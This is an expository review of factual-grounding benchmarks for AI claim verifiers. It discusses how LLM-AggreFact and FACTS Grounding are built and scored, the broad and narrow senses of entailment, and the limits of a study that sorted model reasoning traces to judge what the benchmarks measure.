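# What high scores on factual-grounding benchmarks measure: verification ability, or finding evidence and judging entailment

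## What grounding benchmarks ask and how they are scored

Factual-grounding benchmarks test whether a model can tell if a document supports a statement made by a language model. They exist because models that summarise reports or answer questions from search results sometimes misstate the text they were given, an error called hallucination. Models now score well on these benchmarks, but it is less clear what the scores measure. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, studied the explanations that one model wrote for items from nine datasets. They concluded that high scores mainly reflect an ability to find the relevant passage and judge whether the statement follows from it, and reveal little about how well a model combines evidence or calculates.

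In one short example, the statement to check is "Water boils at 100C" and the document reads "The temperature at which water boils is 212F." The two temperatures are the same, so the document supports the statement, but recognizing this requires converting one unit to the other. MiniCheck-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model trained for this kind of checking, classified the statement as unsupported. One failure proves little, but if few benchmark items are like this one, a model can score well and still get such items wrong.

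A *claim* is the statement being checked, usually a single sentence from a language model's output. The *grounding document* is the text supplied with the claim. A *verifier* is a model that labels the claim "supported" or "unsupported" using only that document. The label records whether the document supports the claim, which can differ from whether the claim is true. If the document wrongly gave the boiling point of water as 300F, the correct label for "Water boils at 100C" would be "unsupported".

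The label records *entailment*, which holds when a reader of the text would infer that the claim is true. Entailment is looser than logical proof because readers also use ordinary knowledge, such as how to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, which the document above doesn't explain. The definition doesn't specify how much of this knowledge a reader may use.

*A Systematic Survey of Claim Verification* (Zerong, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates claim verification, where the reference text comes with the claim, from open-domain fact-checking, where the system must find the text itself. Grounding benchmarks belong to claim verification. "Retrieval" usually means fetching documents from the web or a database, but Rao and Callison-Burch use it to mean locating the right passage inside the supplied document, which is more clearly called *evidence finding*.

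Benchmarks use verifiers in two ways. LLM-AggreFact, the collection that Rao and Callison-Burch analysed, tests verifiers by comparing their labels with human ones. FACTS Grounding, which Jacovi, Wang and colleagues introduced in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), uses verifiers to score another model's answers. The model receives a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes a long answer. Other language models, called *judge models*, then decide whether the document supports every claim in the answer, so the benchmark doesn't measure anything they fail to check. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has since made this test one of four parts of a wider suite.

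### What LLM-AggreFact contains

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark assembled from existing datasets to evaluate a family of small verifiers, also named MiniCheck. The original release had ten datasets, and the figures below describe their test portions.

| Dataset | Claims | Grounding document | Mean words per document | Share unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
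| AggreFact-CNN | news summaries | news article | 563 | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | very short news summaries | news article | 370 | 49% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | summaries of interviews | transcript | 922 | 24% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | summaries of city council meetings | transcript | 915 | 19% |
| WiCE | sentences from Wikipedia | sources the article cites | 1,683 | 69% |
| Reveal | steps in models' reasoning | Wikipedia paragraph | 103 | 77% |
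| ClaimVerify | answers from AI search engines | pages the engine cites | 1,841 | 27% |
| FactCheck-GPT | single facts cut from models' answers | retrieved passage | 100 | 76% |
| ExpertQA | answers to experts' questions in 32 fields | cited or retrieved texts, joined | 506 | 20% |
| LFQA | long answers to everyday questions | texts chosen by people, by models or at random | 380 | 41% |

The work of finding evidence differs across these sets. The verifier gets a passage of about 100 words in FactCheck-GPT, which leaves little to search, while in ClaimVerify it gets more than eighteen times as much text.

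Except in WiCE, the claims came from models doing ordinary tasks, and human annotators labelled them. Tang and colleagues left out the well-known datasets HaluEval and SummEdits because their makers had prompted a model to insert errors. They also excluded FActScore, a set of machine-written biographies, because its annotators might have checked a fact against a different article from the one supplied. A label could then be factually correct but not match the supplied article.

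Several of the source datasets had finer grades than supported and unsupported. WiCE has a middle grade for partial support. FactCheck-GPT has four grades: complete support, partial support, refutation and irrelevance. Tang and colleagues labelled only full support as "supported" and everything else as "unsupported", explaining that outright contradictions are rare in this material. Most corpora in the wider field distinguish refutation from lack of information. Zerong and colleagues examined 65 new corpora, and only 17 had binary labels.

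Merging the labels makes scoring simple, but "unsupported" then covers a document that contradicts the claim, one that doesn't address it, and one that supports most of it but lacks one detail. A verifier gets the same credit for detecting an unfamiliar name in the claim as for calculating, from figures in separate paragraphs, that the claim's total is wrong.

A claim can also contain several facts, and it counts as supported only if the source supports all of them. Tang and colleagues give the example of a radio-style exchange about flight delays. The claim is that some airlines say they can control neither the weather nor labor trouble, and that experts disagree. In the exchange, one speaker predicts that airlines will blame both. The other, an expert, first says that both are within the airlines' control, then concedes the weather ("Weather, I understand") and insists only on labor. The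 claim is therefore unsupported, because the expert ends up disagreeing only about labor. A verifier that stops at the expert's first remark will wrongly accept the claim. The material does include items that require combining remarks, but how common they are is disputed.

Two assumptions limit what such items can look like. The benchmark assumes that one document is enough to support any supported claim. Where a claim comes with several documents, the rule is

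support(claim) = the maximum over documents D of M(D, claim),

with M standing for the verifier's output, 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported. If one document holds half the evidence and another holds the other half, neither earns a 1 and the claim fails. Tang and colleagues found no need to join documents together in the datasets they studied, although in ExpertQA the "document" is already several texts run together. They also concede that their items do not call for reasoning over evidence that lies far apart or in different documents. Evidence synthesis across sources, a large part of what a journalist or a reviewer does, therefore falls outside the test by construction.

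The other assumption is that a sentence can be judged without the sentences before it. This seems not to distort scores, at least with GPT-4, although it is less plausible in theory than the first assumption because many sentences begin with "he" or "this". Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite claims from seven of the sets so that they made sense in isolation. The rewriting changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the set, but GPT-4's own average score as a verifier stayed the same.

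Papers variously describe LLM-AggreFact as nine, ten or eleven datasets. The table lists ten. The benchmark's makers later added RAGTruth, a large collection of answers that models wrote from retrieved text, so LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* gives eleven. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists the same eleven by name. Rao and Callison-Burch give nine, probably because they include RAGTruth but count the two halves of AggreFact as one dataset and the two halves of TofuEval as another.

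The original ten sets held about 28,000 items across their development and test portions. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026), a companion paper about a small verifier, reports 30,400 development and 29,300 test items for the current version, which has eleven sets. If the older sets have kept their size, RAGTruth, the added set, makes up slightly more than half of the benchmark.

### Balanced accuracy and macro F1

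The table's last column shows why nobody reports plain accuracy on this benchmark. In AggreFact-CNN, only one claim in ten is unsupported, so a verifier that always answered "supported", without reading the document, would be right 90% of the time.

Take "supported" as the positive label. TP is then the number of supported claims that the verifier accepts and FN the number it wrongly rejects; TN is the number of unsupported claims it rejects and FP the number it wrongly accepts. Balanced accuracy takes the success rate on each label separately and averages the two:

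balanced accuracy = ½ × [ TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP) ]

Macro F1, which Seo and colleagues use, has the same purpose. It computes an F1 score for each label and averages those:

F1(supported) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1(unsupported) = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

macro F1 = ½ × [ F1(supported) + F1(unsupported) ]

Suppose a set has 90 supported and 10 unsupported claims. Verifier A always answers "supported". Verifier B reads the document, accepts 72 of the 90 supported claims, and rejects 6 of the 10 unsupported ones.

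| | TP | FN | TN | FP | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 47% |
| Verifier B | 72 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 78% | 70% | 61% |

Plain accuracy ranks the useless verifier first. Balanced accuracy and macro F1 both correct this. A verifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% on balanced accuracy whatever the mix of labels, but its macro F1 score depends on the mix. Verifier A gets a macro F1 of 47% here, and would get 33% on a set divided equally between the two labels. A macro F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the proportions of the labels.

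When most answers in a test set are grounded, a judge model can match most human labels and still miss nearly all the ungrounded answers. To choose instructions for their judge models, Jacovi and colleagues tested a set of prompts on 402 answers that people had already labelled, most of them well grounded. With one prompt, GPT-4o's verdicts matched the human labels 83.7% of the time, but it passed 98.4% of the ungrounded answers. Its macro F1 was 47.0, and its error rates imply a balanced accuracy of about 50%, the same as a judge that passes everything.

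Tang and colleagues score LLM-AggreFact by computing balanced accuracy for each dataset and taking the unweighted mean, so WiCE's 358 test items count as much as ExpertQA's 3,702. RAGTruth would contribute one eleventh of this score, but it can contribute half of a tally pooled over all items, such as Rao and Callison-Burch's count of reasoning strategies. A claim that holds for most of the benchmark's items may therefore be misleading about the score.

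Neither measure accounts for what an item requires, so a verifier can score highly while lacking a skill that some items need. If one claim in twenty under each label needs a calculation, a verifier that cannot calculate would still have a balanced accuracy of about 97.5% if it tossed a coin on those claims and judged the rest correctly.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because they also had to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Construct validity* is their term for how well a test score supports the conclusion people draw from it about an underlying ability. For example, the same score on a vocabulary quiz may be excellent evidence of someone's vocabulary but poor evidence of their intelligence.

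*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well papers that introduce language-model benchmarks define what they measure and show that they measure it. Keyword searches, automated screening and manual selection narrowed 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then coded these papers against a fixed list of questions. Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something with no agreed meaning. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured its intended target, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

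If anything, the 53.4% is too high, because for some of the papers counted as presenting evidence, that evidence was the authors' own suggestion that their design captured what users want. The coding also depended partly on judgement. One reviewer coded most papers, and on 46 papers that two reviewers coded, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the general finding of weak justification would hold even if a fair number of papers were coded differently.

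LLM-AggreFact meets these standards better than many benchmarks do. Its makers define the task precisely, test whether differences between verifiers are statistically significant, and state several limits. The criticism of it concerns what Bean and colleagues call content validity, or whether the items cover all the important aspects of the ability. If checking facts includes combining evidence and calculating, and hardly any items require either, a high score is good evidence of a narrower ability than the name suggests.

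Published descriptions disagree about how much reasoning the task requires. Tang and colleagues say that most items in LLM-AggreFact require reasoning across multiple sentences. They give this as their reason for feeding an older verifier whole paragraphs instead of single sentences, and they report that the change raised its scores. Rao and Callison-Burch hold that most of the work is locating and matching relevant text. Both could be right if a matching passage often runs over several sentences, since one team may count reading such a passage as reasoning and the other may count it as extraction.

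## Whether verification is anything more than finding evidence and judging entailment

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "entailment". Rao and Callison-Burch treat finding evidence and judging entailment as only part of verification. But the researchers who defined these tasks used "entailment" broadly, so by their definitions, checking a claim against a document consists entirely of finding the evidence and judging what it entails.

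### The broad sense of entailment

Dagan, Glickman and Magnini defined textual entailment in the opening paper of PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop* (2005), which came out of the first competition on the subject. Their definition, like the one given earlier, rests on what readers would infer with ordinary background knowledge. For example, "Chrétien visited Peugeot's newly renovated car factory" entails "Peugeot manufactures cars", although it doesn't state what Peugeot makes. The inference doesn't have to be certain. One text mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a Mexican cardinal, and the correct label for "the cardinal died in 1993" is "true", even though he might have died of his wounds in 1994.

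The competition later moved to NIST, the US standards institute. In NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), entrants had to find the evidence as well as judge it. For each statement, they received up to 100 sentences that a search engine had drawn from ten news articles, and they had to pick out every sentence that entailed the statement. One of these sentences, which mentions "the Texan" and "his first Tour win", entails that Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France, but only if the reader has learned from the rest of the article that the Texan is Armstrong.

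Work on attribution uses a similar idea. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) calls a statement "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the statement. The paper explicitly allows arithmetic and inferences that take several steps. If a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968, it supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out. In another example, a passage gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films. To conclude that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, a reader has to add the numbers and know that these three films make up the trilogy.

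Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, turned the idea into a working system. They had annotators write 185,445 claims by extracting facts from Wikipedia and altering some of them. Their baseline system checks a claim in three steps:

1. Document retrieval selects the five Wikipedia pages whose wording is most similar to the claim.
2. Sentence selection picks the five most similar sentences from those pages.
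3. An entailment model reads those sentences together with the claim and answers "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

The pipeline has no separate step for combining evidence, although 16.82% of the claims require it. One such claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. According to one Wikipedia page, the riots took place in Los Angeles County, and according to another, this county is the most populous. The system joins the selected sentences into one text and the entailment model has to connect them, so combining evidence counts as part of judging entailment.

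Finding the evidence was the harder part for this system. When Thorne and colleagues supplied the correct sentences, one version of the entailment model labelled 80.82% of the development claims correctly. The full pipeline, which had to find the sentences itself, reached 52.09% with the same model. Grounding benchmarks remove much of this difficulty because they supply the document. In their 2025 survey, Zerong and colleagues still describe finding evidence and then judging entailment as the traditional pipeline.

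Recent work keeps the broad sense too. *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025), which Dagan co-wrote, calls entailment classification "a complex reasoning task". *MiniCheck* describes checking a summary against its source as document-level entailment, yet it trains its verifiers to combine evidence, using pairs of sentences written by GPT-4 that support a fact only when combined.

If entailment includes all this, a grounding benchmark whose scores reflect how well a model finds evidence and judges entailment is measuring what it is supposed to measure.

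### The narrow sense

In their criticism, Rao and Callison-Burch must be using "entailment" in a narrower sense, something like matching one passage to one claim, because they contrast it with combining evidence and calculating.

Entailment is not one skill that a model either has or lacks. In the PASCAL entailment data, the text was usually a single sentence, and Dagan and his co-authors noted that much of the work in the field concerned differences of wording and syntax rather than subtle logic. A model can do well on such data without being ready for a broader task. Thorne and colleagues tested an entailment model trained on SNLI, a collection of short sentence pairs. Given the correct evidence, it labelled only 38.54% of FEVER claims correctly, when guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. The same type of model reached 80.82% after training on FEVER. Differences in subject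 matter and labelling conventions may explain part of this gap, so it doesn't isolate reasoning.

Annotators can also apply a broad definition narrowly. Rashkin and colleagues allow arithmetic in their definition, but they told annotators to apply the "according to" test strictly and to make no assumptions beyond the text. An annotator who followed these instructions closely might reject the 558-minute claim.

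A claim that draws on several passages may also need only narrow entailment. Eliav and colleagues have a model split a claim into smaller claims, look for evidence for each one, and accept the whole only if the document supports every part. For "George Washington was a soldier, born in 1732", one sentence can settle his occupation and another his year of birth, so the verifier makes two narrow judgements. The 558-minute claim requires the reader to derive the total, because no passage states it and the claim cannot be split into parts that the passages state.

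The number of evidence sentences is therefore a poor measure of how much synthesis a dataset requires. In WiCE, according to Zerong and colleagues' figures, 87% of claims have at least two sentences marked as evidence. Some of those sentences may repeat one another, and others may cover separate parts of the claim. In FEVER, annotators found more than one suitable evidence sentence for 31.75% of claims, but only 16.82% of claims required combining sentences.

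If "entailment" is used in the broad sense, any skill that helps a verifier judge support counts as entailment, so no result could contradict the claim that high scores mainly reflect finding evidence and judging entailment. In the narrow sense, the claim is about what benchmark items require, and tests could show it to be false.

Rao and Callison-Burch also blur the distinction between narrow entailment and word matching. They define direct evidence extraction as quoting or paraphrasing a passage that settles the claim, but elsewhere they call it "surface matching". Recognizing a paraphrase takes more than comparing words. Sammons, Vydiswaran and Roth (2010), in *Ask not what Textual Entailment can do for You*, give the example of a text about "the purchase of LexCorp by BMI for $2Bn". The statement "BMI acquired another company" follows from the text but shares almost no words with it,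 while "BMI bought LexCorp for $3.4Bn" shares several but contradicts it. A verifier can judge both statements correctly without combining separate passages or doing a calculation.

### The boiling-point example

In the boiling-point example, the claim's 100C matches the document's 212F:

(212 − 32) × 5/9 = 100

Rao and Callison-Burch attribute MiniCheck-7B's rejection of the claim to surface matching, since "100C" does not appear in the document. That is a plausible guess, but MiniCheck outputs a verdict without an explanation, so the example can't confirm it.

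The verdict may even have been right. The reader has to supply the conversion rule, but PASCAL's definition allows that. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, criticized the PASCAL data for being inconsistent about outside knowledge, but they too would probably accept the claim, because they argue that knowledge of shared calendars and measurement systems can't be separated from knowledge of the language.

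FEVER's rules are stricter. Annotators could use common sense but not their own knowledge of the world. To refute the claim "Colin Firth is a Gemini", they needed both his birthday, 10 September, from his Wikipedia page and a sentence from another page giving the dates for Gemini. An annotator who treated temperature conversion the same way would want a sentence relating Fahrenheit to Celsius, and without one might answer "not enough information". LLM-AggreFact would convert that label to "unsupported", which was MiniCheck's output. A separate problem is that annotators may apply such rules inconsistently, which would make the labels less reliable.

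The example is also weak because most people already know that water boils at 100C, and a verifier that has learned this too could accept the claim without reading the document. NIST's guidelines allow text and knowledge together to entail a statement, but not knowledge alone.

A correct answer therefore proves little. Rao and Callison-Burch report that a much smaller verifier, trained to write out its reasoning, accepted the claim. Its reasoning first equates 100C with 100F, then states that 100C is 212F, without showing any calculation. The verifier may have remembered the two familiar numbers. A better test would use an invented liquid. The claim "it boils at 55C" would be supported if the document gave the boiling point as 131F, and unsupported if it gave 140F. The verifier would still need to know the conversion rule, but it couldn't know the answer in advance.

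### Support, truth and reliability

Verifying a statement ordinarily means establishing that it is true, but grounding labels record only whether the evidence supports it. Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels "true" and "false" because they didn't regard Wikipedia as the only source worth considering. Their system found two pages that disagreed about whether Pakistan had the 41st or the 42nd largest GDP. Each page supports a claim that the other contradicts, so at least one page must be wrong or out of date.

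Judging whether a source is reliable is a further task. Rashkin and colleagues leave it to separate measures of source quality. Zaenen and colleagues similarly distinguish what an author is committed to being true from whether the author deserves trust. Someone who writes "The earth is flat" is committed to that statement, and a reader can't tell from the sentence alone that it is false.

But a verifier does need to keep track of who is making a statement. Zaenen and colleagues criticize a PASCAL item based on a news report that al Qaida, in a statement attributed to it, "claimed" to have kidnapped an American in Riyadh. The official label was that the report entails that a US citizen had been kidnapped, but the reporter only passed on the group's claim and may have doubted it. Judging entailment includes noticing this but not deciding whether to believe al Qaida, and a verifier can get a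 perfect grounding score without being able to decide that.

### Three readings of a high score

Even without truth and reliability, a high score could mean several things:

- **Word matching.** The verifier accepts claims that share enough words with the document.
- **Narrow entailment.** The verifier finds the relevant passage and recognizes whether it states or contradicts the claim, including in different words.
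- **Full verification.** The verifier can also combine separate passages and calculate.

These readings lead to different predictions.

| | Word matching | Narrow entailment | Full verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Rewording the document changes verdicts; adding "not" or changing a number often doesn't | Verdicts survive rewording and change when the decisive passage changes | Verdicts also change when one of several jointly needed facts changes |
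| Model size | Small models do about as well as large ones | Gains level off once models recognize paraphrases reliably | Gains continue as models get better at combining and calculating |
| Explicit reasoning | No gain | Small gain, mainly on claims with several parts | Clear gain on items that need several steps |
| Harder claims | Scores fall to chance or below | Scores fall towards chance when no single passage settles the claim | High scorers keep most of their lead |

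Scores can fall below chance on harder claims if the people who choose the claims avoid easy matches. In the PASCAL data, annotators tried to prevent word overlap from giving away the answer, and accidentally included more negative than positive examples among the pairs with very high overlap. A verifier that relied on overlap would be wrong more often than right on those pairs.

Altered inputs give the most direct evidence, because an experimenter can change one fact and leave the rest of the item alone. The effect of model size on scores is harder to interpret, since larger models improve at many things at once and label errors can make scores level off regardless of what the items require.

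Results on explicit reasoning are also ambiguous. A capable model can add two numbers without writing out the steps, so items may require arithmetic even if explicit reasoning doesn't raise scores. If it does raise scores, the reason may only be that writing things out made the model check every part of the claim, as in Eliav and colleagues' procedure.

If a strong model passes both the benchmark and a test of synthesis on harder claims, that doesn't show that the benchmark measured synthesis, because the model may have an ability that the benchmark never used. A better check is to test many verifiers and see whether those with higher benchmark scores also do better on the harder claims. Even then, general ability could explain part of the relationship.

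### Why one total cannot decide

The benchmark score alone can't distinguish between these readings. Suppose that 80% of a benchmark's items depend on a single passage and 20% require synthesis, with supported and unsupported claims equally common in each group. Two verifiers could then get the same score in very different ways:

| | Single-passage items | Synthesis items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
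| Verifier A | 85% | 50% | 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 50 = 78% |
| Verifier B | 75% | 90% | 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 90 = 78% |

Verifier A does no better than guessing on synthesis, while verifier B is good at it. B is therefore the better choice for checking financial reports, where many claims depend on several figures, but the total scores don't show this.

The mix of items also determines which verifier looks better. If *p* is the share of items that require synthesis, A's total minus B's, in percentage points, is

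10(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 10 − 50*p*

A and B score the same when *p* is 20%. If 5% of items require synthesis, A leads by 7.5 points, and if 40% do, B leads by 10. Researchers disagree about the value of *p* for LLM-AggreFact, so they can't infer either skill from a total score.

Real systems with similar totals can differ just as much. Sammons and colleagues compared entries in the fifth entailment competition. Two scored 68.5% and 67.0% but gave the same label to only 67.5% of the items. With only two possible labels, one system was right and the other wrong on nearly a third of the items. Some teams had built special components for numerical reasoning, but Sammons and colleagues concluded that one couldn't tell from the systems' outputs alone how much these had helped.

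Improving one skill may not raise the total score much either, even if many items require it. Sammons and colleagues point out that most entailment items require a system to get several things right. A perfect tool for working out what "he" or "the company" refers to might barely change the score if the system fails at another step. Similarly, a verifier that learns to add will still reject the 558-minute claim if it can't identify which films make up the trilogy.

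## What reasoning traces show about the datasets

One way to estimate how many items require synthesis is to collect a model's *reasoning traces*, the step-by-step text it writes before each verdict, and sort them by the kind of reasoning they contain. Rao and Callison-Burch did this for LLM-AggreFact.

### Producing and sorting the traces

Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, all 30,400 items in the benchmark's development set. They asked it whether the document entailed the claim, and told it to write a "clear, but short description" of its thinking, followed by YES or NO. Rao and colleagues print the prompt in the companion paper.

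They then discarded every item on which the model's verdict differed from the human label, which removed about 21% of the items and left 24,100. They checked 100 traces by hand for accuracy. Annotators then read 1,000 traces, sampled from every source dataset, and recorded the main strategy each trace used to justify its verdict. They merged and refined their categories as they went, and ended up with six.

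| Pattern | What the trace contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct evidence extraction | A quotation or paraphrase that states or contradicts the claim | The claim says that cleaning a medical instrument before insertion is essential, and the document contains the same sentence |
| Nuance and implication | An inference from context, with no passage that states the claim | The claim says reviewers praised a restaurant's fresh ingredients, and one review says you could "sink your teeth into" the shrimp |
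| Absence of evidence | A statement that the document lacks the information | The claim says mass and energy determine a star's temperature, but the document only explains how to work out the temperature from the star's spectrum |
| Synthesis | Evidence from several sentences or sections | The claim says customers find the food subpar; one review calls it "horrible" and another criticizes the broth |
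| Scope mismatch | A finding that the claim is broader or narrower than the document | The claim says thermodynamics covers energy conservation, mass conservation and chemical equilibrium, but the document supports only the first |
| Step-by-step verification | A check of a procedure or sequence | The claim is a recipe step about returning beef to the pan with three other ingredients, and the document gives the same instructions |

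Direct extraction was by far the most common pattern, and step-by-step verification was rare. Rao and Callison-Burch base their conclusion about high scores mainly on this finding.

The six patterns don't correspond neatly to the skills in dispute. The recipe example is almost a word-for-word match, so an annotator could reasonably have called it direct extraction. The restaurant reviews involve several pieces of evidence, but each review by itself is a reason to accept the claim. The 558-minute claim about the *Lord of the Rings* films is different because no single running time supports the total.

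The coding also has no category for calculation, so annotators would have had to put a trace that involved adding two numbers or converting a unit under another heading. This means the coding can't show how often the items require arithmetic, although the paper says that numerical reasoning is "severely under-represented".

### Differences between the datasets

The patterns varied widely across datasets. Synthesis appeared in about half of the AggreFact-CNN traces. Absence of evidence ranged from under 1% in AggreFact-CNN to over 70% in FactCheck-GPT. Step-by-step verification was most common in RAGTruth, at only about 0.9%.

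The synthesis figure may partly reflect the length of the claims. *MiniCheck* reports that claims in the development portion of AggreFact-CNN average 56 words, compared with averages of 11 to 29 in the other nine original sets. A 56-word summary makes several statements, and a trace that quotes a separate passage for each one will look like synthesis even if the passages don't need to be combined.

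The figures for absence of evidence partly reflect how many claims in each dataset are unsupported. In the development data, 83% of FactCheck-GPT claims are unsupported, compared with 13% in AggreFact-CNN, and missing information will rarely appear in a trace as a reason to accept a claim. Even so, AggreFact-CNN's figure of under 1% is low for a set with 13% unsupported claims. Most of those claims may contradict or overstate the article, or GPT-4o-mini may have wrongly accepted many of them, so that the filter removed them.

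Scope mismatches and implication were more prominent in FactCheck-GPT and WiCE. This is expected, because both datasets originally had a grade for partial support.

Rao and Callison-Burch also observe that datasets with a lot of direct extraction tend to have little synthesis. If each trace has only one primary pattern, this is largely because the shares must add up to 100%.

Differences between datasets affect how much synthesis contributes to the benchmark score, because the score weights each dataset equally regardless of size. AggreFact-CNN has only 459 development items, about 1.5% of the total, so its synthesis traces barely affect a pooled count. If half of those items really required synthesis, they would make up about 0.75% of the pool but about 4.5% of the score.

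### The errors of a small verifier

In the second part of the study, Rao and Callison-Burch trained ClaimTrace, a one-billion-parameter verifier, on the 24,100 traces. ClaimTrace has the same base model and training data as ThinknCheck, the verifier in the companion paper, and the two papers report matching error figures. Rao and Callison-Burch tested ClaimTrace on general claims from LLM-AggreFact, scientific claims from the SciFact dataset, and mathematical claims.

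The mathematical claims came from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o turn each problem into a document, a claim with the correct answer, and a claim with a plausible wrong answer. This produced 2,634 items, half of them supported.

| Error | What goes wrong | Reported frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap bias | The verifier accepts a claim because its wording resembles the document's | 5.3% of all general items |
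| Insufficient aggregation | It fails to combine information from several sentences | 4.6% of all general items; 22.7% of errors on mathematical claims |
| Negation or temporal confusion | It mishandles a negation or the timing of events | 32.8% of errors on scientific claims |
| Overcautiousness | It rejects a claim because the document doesn't spell out every part | 41.4% of errors on scientific claims; 25.0% on mathematical claims |
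| Arithmetic error | It understands the problem but gets the calculation wrong | 43.2% of errors on mathematical claims |

Another type, hallucinated justification, covers confident reasoning that has no basis in the document.

One scientific example was the claim that the 1,000 Genomes Project makes it possible to map certain rare genetic variants. The verifier rejected it because the number of genomes wasn't in the document. In a mathematical example, the verifier also rejected the claim that Janet makes $18 a day at a farmers' market, although the document contained all the figures needed to calculate it.

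The percentages for general claims have a different base from the others. Rao and Callison-Burch describe the 5.3% for lexical overlap, the largest of five error types, as a share of all examples. The companion paper doesn't specify the base, but 5.3% can't be a share of errors, because the largest of five types must account for at least 20% of them. The companion paper's verifier had a balanced accuracy of 78.1%, so it probably made mistakes on roughly 22% of items. Lexical overlap would then account for about a quarter of its errors and insufficient aggregation for about a fifth.

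These figures count somewhat against the idea that the benchmark mainly tests matching. The verifier's most common error was accepting claims because of shared wording, so relying on matching does lower scores. If the verifier failed on 4.6% of items because it didn't combine evidence, then at least 4.6% of items required combining evidence, plus any such items it got right. This estimate assumes that whoever classified the errors identified their causes correctly. In the published example of lexical overlap, about a football manager's complaint over a penalty, the only explanation is that the verifier matched surface phrases, with no account of which part of the claim was unsupported.

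The results on mathematical claims are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on anyone's interpretation of a trace. The companion verifier labelled 52.2% of these claims correctly and MiniCheck-7B labelled 51.3%, where guessing would give 50%. On LLM-AggreFact, the two scored 78.1% and 77.4%. A model can therefore do well on the benchmark even if it can barely check a calculation.

This doesn't show how many LLM-AggreFact items involve calculation. Even if 44% of the items required arithmetic, a verifier could score 78% by guessing on those and judging all the others correctly. Both verifiers are also small, so their failures are weak evidence of how larger models with similar scores would do.

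### The items that the filter removed

The trace analysis covers only items on which GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human label. Rao and Callison-Burch used this filter to ensure good traces, which makes sense for training a verifier but is a problem for measuring what the benchmark requires, because a model is more likely to fail on hard items. If GPT-4o-mini struggled with claims that required several calculations, the filter would have removed many of them, and calculation would look rarer than it is in the benchmark.

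The possible size of this effect is easy to work out. The filter kept 24,100 of 30,400 items, or 79.3%. If *q* is a pattern's share of the kept items, its share *p* of all the items must lie within these limits:

0.793*q* ≤ *p* ≤ 0.793*q* + 0.207

The lower limit counts none of the discarded items as part of the pattern, and the upper limit counts all of them. The paper's text gives no overall percentages, so the shares in the first column here are only illustrative.

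| Share of kept items | Lowest possible share of all items | Highest possible share of all items |
|---|---|---|
| 70% direct extraction | 55% | 76% |
| 10% synthesis | 8% | 29% |
| 1% step-by-step verification | 1% | 22% |

Direct extraction would remain the majority even in the worst case. It is much less certain that the other patterns are rare, since synthesis could make up 8% to 29% of the benchmark. The extremes are unlikely. If synthesis made up 10% of the kept items and 30% of the discarded ones, it would make up about 14% overall.

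Some discarded items may also be easy ones with incorrect human labels. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a model that guesses is right about half the time, so some hard items will have survived the filter by luck, along with traces that poorly explain how to solve them. Rao and Callison-Burch set aside the disagreements as beyond the scope of their paper. Having people classify a few hundred of the discarded items would show how much the filter matters.

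### Problems with the counts

The paper reports 27,988 instances of direct extraction across 24,100 traces. This is impossible if each trace has only one primary pattern, which is how the method section describes the labeling. The final figure may count several patterns per trace, count individual steps, or include the discarded items.

Nearly every trace quotes or paraphrases the document at some point, including traces that go on to combine passages. So if a trace could be assigned several patterns, the count for direct extraction could be high even if many traces also involved synthesis.

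The paper also doesn't explain how the classification of 1,000 traces became a distribution over all 24,100. If a language model or another automatic classifier labelled the rest, its error rate would matter. *LiTEx* (2025) gives some idea of how high that rate could be. It sorted people's explanations of entailment judgements into eight categories, such as word meaning, missing information and background knowledge, and tested whether models could reproduce the sorting. GPT-4o chose the right category for 58.3% of the explanations, and the best model trained for the task did so for 70.2%. With errors on that scale, misclassified traces could easily outnumber the correctly classified ones in a category with a true share of about 1%.

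If the dataset percentages come directly from the 1,000 hand-coded traces, each is based on a small sample. An equal split across nine datasets would give about 111 traces per dataset, so the 0.9% figure for step-by-step verification in RAGTruth would represent a single trace.

Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that the coding was subjective, but they don't report how often annotators agreed. In *LiTEx*, two annotators sorted explanations with an agreement of 0.862, where 1 is perfect. The annotators of the verification traces may not have agreed as closely, especially since categories such as step-by-step verification and direct extraction overlap so much.

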